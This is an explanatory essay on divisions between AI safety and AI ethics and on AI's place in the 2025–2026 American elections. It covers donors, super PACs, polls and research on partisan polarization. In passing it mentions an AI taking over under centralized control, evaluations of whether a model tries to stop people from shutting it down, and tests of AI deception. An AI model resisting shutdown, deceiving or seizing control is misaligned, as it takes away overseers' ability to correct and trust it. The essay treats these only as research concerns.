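This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract ordinary readers. It doesn't show what happens to a regulator with a small staff or a foundation with a fixed budget, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats those questions as open. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of research collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, but this doesn't show that one field has taken the other's funding.

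Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Bristow and colleagues point out that companies can still benefit from the worry, because it makes their products sound powerful and lets them call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on present ones. An advocate can reduce this benefit by supporting rules that apply to models already on sale.

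### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

People who disagree about which political questions belong to AI risk may also disagree about what politics is. According to LessWrong's entry *Conflict vs Mistake*, mistake theorists think society's problems come from people being bad at achieving common goals, while conflict theorists blame adversaries with incompatible goals.

Scott Alexander popularized the distinction in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with doctors debating how to cure a patient they all want to save, while conflict theorists treat it like war. Conflict theorists think debate has limited uses. When an employee asks for a raise, in their view, the result depends mostly on how much power each side has. They also think that staying neutral between the powerful and the powerless helps the powerful.

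Extinction seems to fit mistake theory, because it would kill chief executives along with everyone else. Discrimination often looks more like a conflict, since a company may save money by using biased software that unfairly rejects applicants. A conflict theorist who hears discrimination called an attached cause may therefore think that AI safety advocates are protecting the company, even if they only meant to stay on their subject.

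But AI risk involves conflicts of interest too. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, far more than the company would earn. But if the company is worth $200 billion and can't lose more than that, its own expected loss is only $2 billion. Its executives could fully understand the risk and still want to go ahead. A law requiring enough insurance might change their minds when better arguments wouldn't, and the company would have a reason to fight that law.

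Advocates can therefore accept a good deal of conflict theory and still avoid attached causes. They need to notice who gains from a weak law, but they can do that without joining every other fight against the same company. Persuasion still matters in a conflict. Alexander imagined a dishonest expert hired by the rich to argue against helping the poor. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) pointed out that the people who believe this expert are mistaken, so argument could win them over. Alexander later argued in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* that simple versions of conflict theory are wrong, but added that this doesn't make simple versions of mistake theory right.

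### Is the divide a false binary?

Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety camps relies too much on stereotypes. They wrote after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, which ethics researchers criticized for neglecting harms that were already happening. According to the stereotypes, the ethics camp cares only about present injustice and thinks AI is overhyped, while the safety camp cares only about extinction and sees it as a technical problem. Many people fit neither description, and both camps include people on the political left and right. Neither camp trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and they support many of the same laws.

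The paper doesn't deny that the camps differ. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build AI they can't control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their values differ too, since safety researchers tend to want to help as many people as possible, including future generations, and ethics researchers tend to put the worst off first. Bristow and colleagues suggest five remedies:

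- Institutions can give different teams responsibility for different harms.
- People from both camps can work together on particular proposals, such as legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models.
- Researchers can test disputed claims, including whether the camps really compete for money and attention.
- People can say publicly when they agree with the other camp or disagree with their own.
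- Governments and companies can involve the public in decisions about AI, so that neither camp controls the agenda.

Later research gives some support to working together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined 3,555 papers and found several problems that both fields study. Separate teams are a more doubtful remedy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't want AI companies to separate their ethics and safety teams, because each would miss what the other knew. But separate teams do make sure that somebody is responsible for each harm, so a sensible compromise might be to keep both and have them test models together.

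These remedies only require relaxing the rule against attached causes a little. A safety advocate can say that ethics researchers were right about a biased hiring program and then return to her own subject. Some conservatives may see even this as taking the left's side, but if she pretends not to know about the program, she will lose the trust of people who could help her pass a law on testing.

### Ngo's case for political thinking

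Richard Ngo, who gave the Boston talk on the movement's three waves, believes people in AI safety need to think much more about politics and society. Otherwise, he warned, they might centralize control of AI in a way that makes it easier for an AI to take over, or regulate companies so badly that nobody can use safety techniques. In his view, effective altruists were good at imagining the distant future but thought too little about the next twenty years of politics.

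Ngo told listeners not to simply believe his own theory, which was that two forces explain much of modern politics. Technology gives very talented people far more influence, and bureaucracy keeps growing. People who fear the growing influence of talented people tend to see AI risk as a risk of anarchy, in which a few terrorists or companies could do enormous damage, so they want central control. Ngo associated this view with Democrats. People who fear bureaucracy tend to worry that a few officials or companies will control AI, so they want to spread it widely. He associated this view with Republicans and Elon Musk. He worried that this disagreement would split AI safety into hostile camps, and wanted rules with checks and balances strong enough for both sides to trust.

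Most of this politics is necessary. An advocate who wants a new agency to license AI has to ask who could abuse the agency, and a theory of why institutions fail may help her design it. She can also think about politics without campaigning, for example by studying both parties without endorsing a candidate.

Ngo also mentioned in the talk that he had just argued on Twitter that a Republican victory in that year's election would probably be better, and he blamed regulation for Europe's slower growth. A reader replied that population explained nearly all of the gap. The American economy had grown by about 55% and its population by about 20%, compared with 35% and 5% in Europe. With Europe's population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 = 1.36). Ngo could have dropped the comparison without weakening his case for checks and balances on AI.

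Ngo also listed harms that he thought environmentalists had caused, such as blocking nuclear power. One reader, a public critic of mainstream environmentalism, found the passage so extreme that it was hard to take seriously, and thought it would lose Ngo listeners over a side issue. Ngo answered that he had been provocative on purpose, because he would rather change a few people's minds deeply than persuade everyone a little. But he accepted that including so much about environmentalism in a talk about AI was "probably a bit of an own goal".

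One reader of the essay on second causes pointed out that many people in AI safety see their causes as one problem, or as having the same root, and gave Ngo's political thinking as an example. Someone who believes that failing institutions are the main reason AI is dangerous will consider institutional reform necessary, even where it has nothing to do with AI. To pass the test, she would have to show that a particular reform would make AI safer, and that a narrower rule for AI companies wouldn't work as well. She may also be able to take more risks in an essay than in a lobbying campaign, because an essay that loses half its readers can still be worthwhile if the others learn a great deal, while a lobbyist who needs sixty votes in the Senate can't lose half the senators.

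## AI risk in American party politics, 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2026, a lobbyist who needed sixty senators had to seek their support during an election campaign in which AI was an issue. Between 2020 and 2024, no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In the 2026 campaign, 659 did, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news article that draws on Politico's reporting. Two networks of wealthy donors backed rival candidates, and President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax".

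AI was a more partisan issue among politicians than among voters or major donors. Republican and Democratic voters were about equally worried about AI, and the biggest AI donors supported candidates in both parties. Politicians differed by party, although each party was also divided.

### Voters

Pew and Politico asked Americans how worried they were, Gallup and CNBC asked about rules, and Annenberg asked about data centres:

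| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | Americans | The increased use of AI in daily life | About half more concerned than excited |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Whether AI has the potential to "destroy humanity" | 63% yes |
| Gallup, September 2025 | US adults | Keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
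| CNBC, autumn 2026 | Registered voters | Pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes rules | 52% for a pause, 32% against |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 voters | A data centre near their home | 61% against, 14% in favour |

Republicans and Democrats were similarly worried about AI. In Pew's poll, about half of each party were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and about 10% of each were more excited, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*. Majorities in both parties thought AI could destroy humanity, according to Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a column that dismisses the worry as baseless. The wording of both polls matters, because someone concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking of homework or customer service, and someone who puts the chance of extinction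 at 1% could truthfully say that AI has the potential to cause it.

Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports Gallup's finding that 80% of all adults wanted rules on AI, and many Republicans must have been among them. If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 45% of adults, everyone else could account for at most 55 of the 80 points. The other 25 would have to come from the Republican group, which means at least 56% of it wanted rules. The same reasoning doesn't work for the pause, which had 52% support in the CNBC survey reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, because that support could in principle have come entirely from other people.

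Data centres are unpopular in both parties too. Gage's *The AI Factions*, a regularly updated guide to AI politics, reports that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose having one nearby.

The effect of all this on people's votes is harder to measure. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But Blaze Media's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026) reports that the same subject ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times and Siena survey, citing a pro-technology Democrat who used to work at Google. Both results may be right. A voter asked directly about data centres may say they matter a great deal, but think first of the economy when asked what matters most. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it counted people who were voting about their electricity bills.

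### Donors

Much of the election money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give to candidates directly. The main one on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and supports national AI rules that would override stricter state ones. It has an affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network as modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to spend heavily on candidates of both parties.

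Four people gave nearly all the money. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026).

The network's main committee reported receiving $50.3 million by the end of 2025, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many news stories say the network raised $125 million that year, and at least one attributes this figure to official filings. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes it to the network itself, and it probably included promised money. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* had reported $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and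 another $50 million from Brockman, but the FEC report shows that each side had paid only half by the end of 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz paid the rest in February 2026, but Brockman never paid his remaining half.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) says nobody can use this money to influence any candidate's election. But by the end of September the nonprofit had given about $23 million to the network's Democratic and Republican super PACs, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* (both 2026). If Anthropic's condition held, the $23 million came from other donors, whom the nonprofit doesn't have to name.

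Published totals for the two sides' spending differ a good deal. CNBC added up FEC filings. Gage (2026) took her figures from Transformer's tracker for the post-election edition of her guide. Bloomberg published its own totals in an article that NDTV Profit ran as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Count | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, to 20 October | $34 million | $39 million |
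| Gage, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Citation Needed, November | $37.3 million | |
| Transformer, to 1 December | | $26.4 million (Public First's two party committees only) |
| Bloomberg, after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (Public First only) |

Gage's figure for the industry is almost certainly too low, because CNBC had already found $34 million in filings from before 20 October. Bloomberg's totals may be higher because they include advertising on issues, state races and staff, while the FEC-based counts cover only spending for or against federal candidates. The $63 million figure for Public First came from the group itself and is more than twice what its two party committees reported. By any of these counts, both sides spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election.

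Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed. It spent another $8.2 million against one Democrat, Alex Bores, and nothing against any Republican. Bores, a New York state legislator, had written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety protocols and report breaches.

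Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress and lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%. Super PACs that favour AI rules spent $21.3 million on Bores's behalf, about $15 million of it from Public First's Democratic committee. Gage points out that Bores's supporters outspent the industry by 2.6 to 1, though news stories often present the result as the industry's great victory. Lasher also received about $10 million in help from his former boss, Michael Bloomberg, who gave no AI-related reason for it.

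The race angered donors on both sides. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman cancelled his second $25 million. For *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) interviewed Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, who had started giving because of Leading the Future. He feared that politicians would say nothing about AI if a rich group was waiting to attack them.

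### What the money bought

Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The industry mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win, so these results don't show that its money was more effective. According to Gage, it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. One was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Darline Graham lost a seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

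Whether the candidates Public First backed won depended mainly on their party. The Democrats won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Most of the Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that election, so a Democrat who favoured AI rules might well have won without outside support.

Two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage credits them with "11 for 11", but her lists name only ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and he is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for the party, and she warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of party affiliation.

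Voters also decided about forty local ballot measures on data centres, about half of them in Ohio, and the industry lost nearly all of them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that some of these measures banned or suspended construction, while others only changed zoning or approval rules. A vote for a zoning rule is weak evidence of the voter's views on AI risk.

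Neither network seems to have been confident that campaigning on AI would win a general election. Both spent most of their money in primaries and then largely stopped supporting candidates directly, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Leading the Future's early advertisement for a Texas Republican didn't mention AI, but praised him as a Trump conservative who would help America beat China.

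### Politicians

By the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration wanted one national framework for AI, rapid construction of data centres and an end to most state regulation. It had been trying to limit state regulation for more than a year. A budget bill would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over such laws. In spring 2026, his administration was pressing for a single federal framework, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. In September, with a Politico poll showing widespread fear of AI, Trump called that fear a hoax.

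The administration had also attacked Anthropic by name. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, reports that David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the company "left-wing". Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would suit its business. He also said it had hired Democratic staff to lobby for the Biden administration's AI policies.

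The spending figures only partly support his "left-wing" label. The Democratic committee accounted for about 70% of spending by Public First's two party committees, but most of that, $15 million, went to supporting Bores in his primary. Excluding that race, the Republican committee spent more than twice as much as the Democratic one ($7.9 million against $3.5 million), which would be unusual for a group trying to defeat Republicans.

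The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss, and Sacks is not alone in making it. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics have suspected Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. A company with many lawyers may welcome a rule that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. As with the contractors who warned of a race with China, a possible financial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, not proof that they are false.

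Many Republicans disagreed with the White House on AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Trump's policy was unpopular because a representative of Big Tech was advising him (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). In Utah the White House pressed Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill. He refused, campaigned against the industry's money and won his state senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor, who then endorsed state AI rules.

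Democrats were more willing to campaign against technology companies, but they didn't agree on policy either. House Democrats set up a commission on AI whose co-chairs included Josh Gottheimer, whom Think Big endorsed, and Valerie Foushee, who had narrowly beaten a more progressive Democrat in her primary with the help of over $1.6 million from Public First. When Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, some of his colleagues warned that such attacks could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI. The party's union supporters were also split. Construction workers wanted the jobs that data centres bring, while teachers' unions helped fund Guardrails Alliance.

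Some alliances crossed party lines. The socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke at the same event against AI in September. The Great American AI Act had a sponsor from each party and opponents from both. The parties' leaders differed, but a person's party was still a poor guide to their view of a particular AI law.

### How the conflict reaches technical discussion

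Readers may place a researcher on a political side even if she never mentions a party. This can happen in several ways, some already seen in public and others only plausible.

According to Gage, people who fear extinction use "safety" to mean preventing it. For AI ethics groups the word means preventing discrimination, and for Trump's populist supporters it means protecting children. The investors who want lighter regulation take it as a cover for regulatory capture. "Accountability" can likewise mean testing models or taking companies to court.

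A researcher who publishes a paper on "safety evaluations" may therefore lose some readers at the title. Replacing a political example such as Nixon with a neutral one such as a café won't get them back, because they associate AI safety itself with a political side. It may help to name exactly what she tested, such as whether a model tries to stop people from shutting it down. Gage's list comes from observing political groups, so how readers of technical papers would react is a guess.

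The name of a community can also come to signal political allegiance. Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores said that groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing him. Popular Information calls this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had funded before his arrest. By October 2026 Trump's allies were attacking safety advocates connected to the movement, according to Curi. A reader influenced by these attacks may discount anything posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a proof. Decoupling should prevent this, but only if the reader agrees to judge the proof separately from where it appeared.

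In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The same week, the company reported that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats loudly demanding regulation in response. A Townhall columnist instead accused the heads of AI companies, who had given similar warnings, of feeding a moral panic about their own product.

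An incident can be a good reason for a law, but people reason badly when they decide whether to believe a report by which law it helps. A supporter of regulation can quote the attempts and leave out that Anthropic stopped them, while an opponent can do the reverse. Asking people to decouple won't stop them from thinking about motives when they have to take a report on trust. The New Republic itself wondered whether the resignation was a cry for help, a personal-branding stunt or a marketing gimmick.

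Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 each to Public First's Democratic and Republican super PACs, according to Transformer's records. Researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, an AI safety organisation, have given money to the same side of the dispute. These donations don't show that their research is biased. They may well have donated because of what they found, and Leike's gifts suggest that he cares about the rules and not about which party passes them.

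An author who has donated $200,000 to a campaign for AI rules would be embarrassed by a result that made the rules look unnecessary. An author whose shares in an AI company would lose value if the rules passed also has a stake in the result. Neutral examples don't remove this pressure, because it is on the author rather than the reader. Decoupling doesn't help either when readers have to trust the author's account of an experiment, so the author should disclose the donation next to the result.

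An opponent can use a candid remark from an internal argument in a campaign. For technical debates about AI risk this is still conjecture, but similar things have happened. A Townhall columnist supported his case against the AI industry by quoting an unflattering remark about OpenAI's chief executive, which he attributed to one of the company's board members. Critics of Scott Alexander had earlier used comments from his readers' political thread in much the same way.

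Suppose a LessWrong member shows that a popular test for deception in AI models overstates how deceptive they are. An advertisement could then claim that even AI doomers admit the tests are rigged. By being candid, she would have given her opponents something to quote, like an advocate who admits her policy's drawbacks.

After seeing an advertisement like that, the next person to find a flaw might keep it to herself. This is also conjecture, because nobody can count the posts that people decide not to write. Eliosoff's fear was that politicians, who can lose elections, would stay silent.

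Withholding even a few results for political reasons could mislead readers. Suppose researchers run 20 tests, and 10 find a model more dangerous than expected while 10 find it less so. If they publish all of the first kind but withhold four of the second, anyone who counts the published results will conclude that about 63% of tests were alarming, when the true figure was 50%. The overall impression would be wrong even if every published paper were accurate, used neutral examples and described its own weaknesses. An anonymous survey asking researchers whether they had withheld a result for political reasons would give some idea of how common this is.

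People who care mainly about the political fight over AI may join forums that discuss technical questions about AI risk. Gage expects many more progressive groups to take up AI as part of their campaign against concentrated wealth, but she is writing about political organisations, whose members may have no interest in LessWrong. So far, the known moves have been in the other direction, by people like Eliosoff who went from effective altruism into electoral politics.

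If such newcomers did arrive, the forums' rules would catch only some of them. Moderators can keep a post about a candidate off the front page, but they would have more trouble with someone who writes about auditing AI models, a permitted subject, and supports every argument for stricter audits because his party wants them. His posts could be relevant and timeless and never mention a party. Other members would notice the problem only after several months in which he hadn't criticized any argument for his own side.

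## Should AI safety advocates avoid taking a party's side?

Researchers can keep party politics out of a paper, but advocates who want a law need votes from politicians, nearly all of whom belong to a party. Advocates could court both parties equally, try to pass laws before the public takes sides, welcome one party's vocal support, or join whichever camp already dislikes AI companies. People in AI safety have argued for each of these approaches. They disagree mainly about how issues become polarized along party lines.

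### Four theories of polarization

People who favour careful bipartisanship think an issue polarizes once it becomes associated with one political camp. American officials, for example, treated gun control mostly as a question of crime and public safety until 1977, when activists at the National Rifle Association's convention in Cincinnati shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Guns became part of people's political identity, and states later passed more extreme laws in both directions. They fear that if AI polarized in the same way, one party might come to oppose safety rules on principle.

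Supporters of staying nonpartisan see the ozone layer as a hopeful precedent. The evidence of damage was clear, industry helped work out a solution, and the parties never fought much over it. These supporters want advocates to appeal to values that both parties share, brief both parties every year, and give journalists of different politics early access to reports. They also want advocates to distance AI safety from AI ethics, which many conservatives associate with the left, without appearing to oppose it.

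Others think advocates have little influence over whether AI becomes partisan. They argue that almost any issue that gets enough attention in the United States becomes partisan, because there are only two serious parties and candidates must first win primaries among committed supporters. Someone who expects this to happen to AI by 2028 should try to keep attention low and pass useful laws in the meantime. Political writers use the term "Secret Congress" for bipartisan lawmaking that succeeds because it gets little attention. The FRONTIER Act, which has a sponsor from each party, might pass this way.

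In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the LessWrong user garrison (2026) argues that when a politician takes up a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause looks no worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what garrison calls the "Minneapolis occupation" after fierce partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. Partisan attacks on Joe Biden's handling of the border didn't make him want looser controls. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing number plates, many people on the right posted that they disliked him but agreed. Trump may be the only person who could order a freeze on advanced AI, and garrison thinks only heavy public pressure would move him. Many people with audiences large enough to create that pressure are partisan.

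Alex McCoy, who works to build support from the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues for an alliance. He told Transformer that safety advocates can't match the AI industry's money and influence through persuasion alone, so they need allies with power of their own. He expects those allies to turn out for protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who campaigns about the risk of extinction, said advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". On this view, the conflict that matters is between AI companies and the people they affect, and it has already started.

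Some people who want to stop advanced AI would make a similar bargain with the nationalist right, whom Geoffrey Miller addressed in a speech in Washington. The two groups could disagree about other things, but both would have to support a halt for long enough to achieve it. Critics argue that a lasting halt would need an agreement with China, and that some nationalists want the United States to leave even the United Nations.

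### What happens when a party takes a position

Psychologists test the influence of parties by telling people where a party stands and seeing whether their opinions change. For the experiments in *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students a newspaper report about an invented welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with food stamps, housing and full medical insurance. The strict version paid $250 and cut people off after eighteen months. The report said that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives and 10% of the other's supported the plan. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

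| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Strict, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Strict, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh welfare plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, and conservatives preferred a generous plan from Republicans to a harsh one from Democrats. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who saw no party label preferred the generous plan, rating it 4.75 against 3.31 for the harsh one. Party labels reversed this preference, and students who knew a lot about welfare were no less affected. Yet students in the first experiment rated the details of the plan as a strong influence on their opinion (5.71 out of 7) and their party's view as a weak one (3.25).

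These results give some reason to worry about a party leader coming out against AI safety, but the samples were small, with 72 students in the main analysis of the first experiment, and the plans were imaginary, so nobody had an existing opinion of them. Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that parties were more persuasive when they took a position people didn't expect of them, although for Democrats the difference could have been chance. If this holds for AI, a Republican senator who calls for strict rules on technology companies may change more minds than a Democrat who does so.

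A much larger experiment suggests that following a party doesn't stop people from responding to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, asked more than 5,000 Trump or Biden voters for their opinions on five issues each, drawn from a set of 24 real ones. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

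The leader's position changed opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's opposition lowers a voter's support for AI rules by 0.5 points and a good argument raises it by 0.3. The results suggest that the effects add up, so hearing both would lower her support by only 0.2 points. If loyalty made her ignore the argument, her support would fall by the full 0.5.

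Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, checked the analysis independently and reached the same result. This gives advocates reason to keep making their case to a party whose leader has rejected it. The leader's rejection can still do harm, because voters may hear from him every day and read a good argument about AI only once a year. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that the experiment also left out the talking points that partisan media usually supply along with a leader's position. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, note that perhaps hundreds of experiments have shown that party positions influence opinion, but few have shown how long the influence lasts.

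The choice of messenger can still matter a lot. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments on how to persuade Americans to get vaccinated and take other precautions against Covid. Partisan endorsers often made people less willing to be vaccinated, and an endorsement from Trump polarized them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely polarized people. This is some of the best evidence for careful bipartisanship, and it counts against garrison's claim, since most Americans supported vaccination.

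According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on their party when they had clear information about a policy, but that urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. An advocate would therefore do better to explain what an audit involves than to ask senators' constituents to set politics aside.

### Evidence about new technologies and AI

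Welfare and waterboarding are long-standing disputes, whereas many voters know little about AI regulation, so solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it) may be a closer comparison. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, people heard about the technology from a messenger of their own party or the other one. Hearing from their own side raised support by 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 4% of the scale. In Cohen's first experiment, a party's support moved liberals by 2.31 points on a scale with a range of 6, or nearly 40%. The two experiments used different kinds of label, but the comparison suggests that one partisan messenger changes opinion far less than news of a whole party's position.

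The evidence on AI comes mostly from surveys and the behaviour of lawmakers. *How new issues become polarized* found broad support for early AI policy among legislators of both parties, including for some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this to the newness of the subject, since parties had no established positions on it, interest groups hadn't formed lasting coalitions, and no committee or agency was clearly responsible for it. This fits the view that useful laws should pass early. The study also lists four things that might make an issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, which groups take part, and which institutions handle it. Advocates have some control over all four, so whether AI becomes partisan doesn't depend only on how much attention it gets.

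Voters have not followed the attention theory's prediction either. In 2023 Republicans were about 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, judging by the changes Pew Research Center reports. By June 2025 the gap had narrowed to one point, even though AI had received a great deal of attention in those two years. Democrats and Republicans also viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024. By May 2026, however, The Washington Times (2026) was reporting a wide gap, with Republicans much more favourable. If the parties divide over AI, they may divide first over whether to trust the people building it.

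### The climate precedent

Climate change is the example that worries advocates most. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The gap has since grown to around 50 percentage points. Scientific evidence of warming became stronger over the same period, so it can't alone explain why Republicans became less likely to say warming had begun.

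The partisan split over climate change began before Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released his film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, though people often blame him for it. If he had caused it, that would support careful bipartisanship, since the cause's most famous advocate had been one party's candidate for president. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for a climate treaty in the autumn of 1997, and found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart. Attention to the issue had also risen, so the episode also fits the theory that attention causes polarization. Meanwhile, fossil fuel companies were paying for campaigns that cast doubt on the science, which supports the view that a threatened industry will start a fight even if advocates are polite.

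These explanations are hard to separate because everything happened at about the same time in one country, but comparing it with other countries helps. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues studied 25 countries and found that the link between conservative views and doubt about climate change was weak in most of them, and stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any other. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, called for international action on climate change at the United Nations in 1989, and nearly every MP who voted on the Climate Change Act of 2008 supported it.

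So an issue can get plenty of attention and support from the left without conservatives rejecting it, which counts against the view that polarization is inevitable. People who hold that view can point to American primaries and the two-party system, which American advocates have to work with. But Australia has no such primaries, and its parties still fought over carbon pricing for years until a conservative government repealed it in 2014. Party leaders' choices seem to matter as much as the electoral system. A cross-party agreement can also end long after it is made. In October 2025 the British Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

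Climate change doesn't quite refute garrison's claim, which covers only causes that are both popular and important to voters. Americans have usually cared more about the economy than about the climate. Gun control is a harder case for the claim. In 2013, after a massacre at a primary school, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. The cause stayed popular even though Democrats championed it, as garrison would predict, but the bill failed in the Senate, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

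### Who pays for the advocates?

A movement can look partisan because of its donors, even if its advocates never mention a party. Much of the money for AI safety has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on the advice of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Around the end of 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy recommended grants on AI governance, said Good Ventures had indicated that it didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy.

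Muehlhauser denied that the foundation avoided everything even slightly right of centre. Many groups it funded worked with Republicans, and his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work, but that promising projects were scarce. A critic answered that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so even partial reluctance would discourage people from starting conservative groups. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, especially for his own team.

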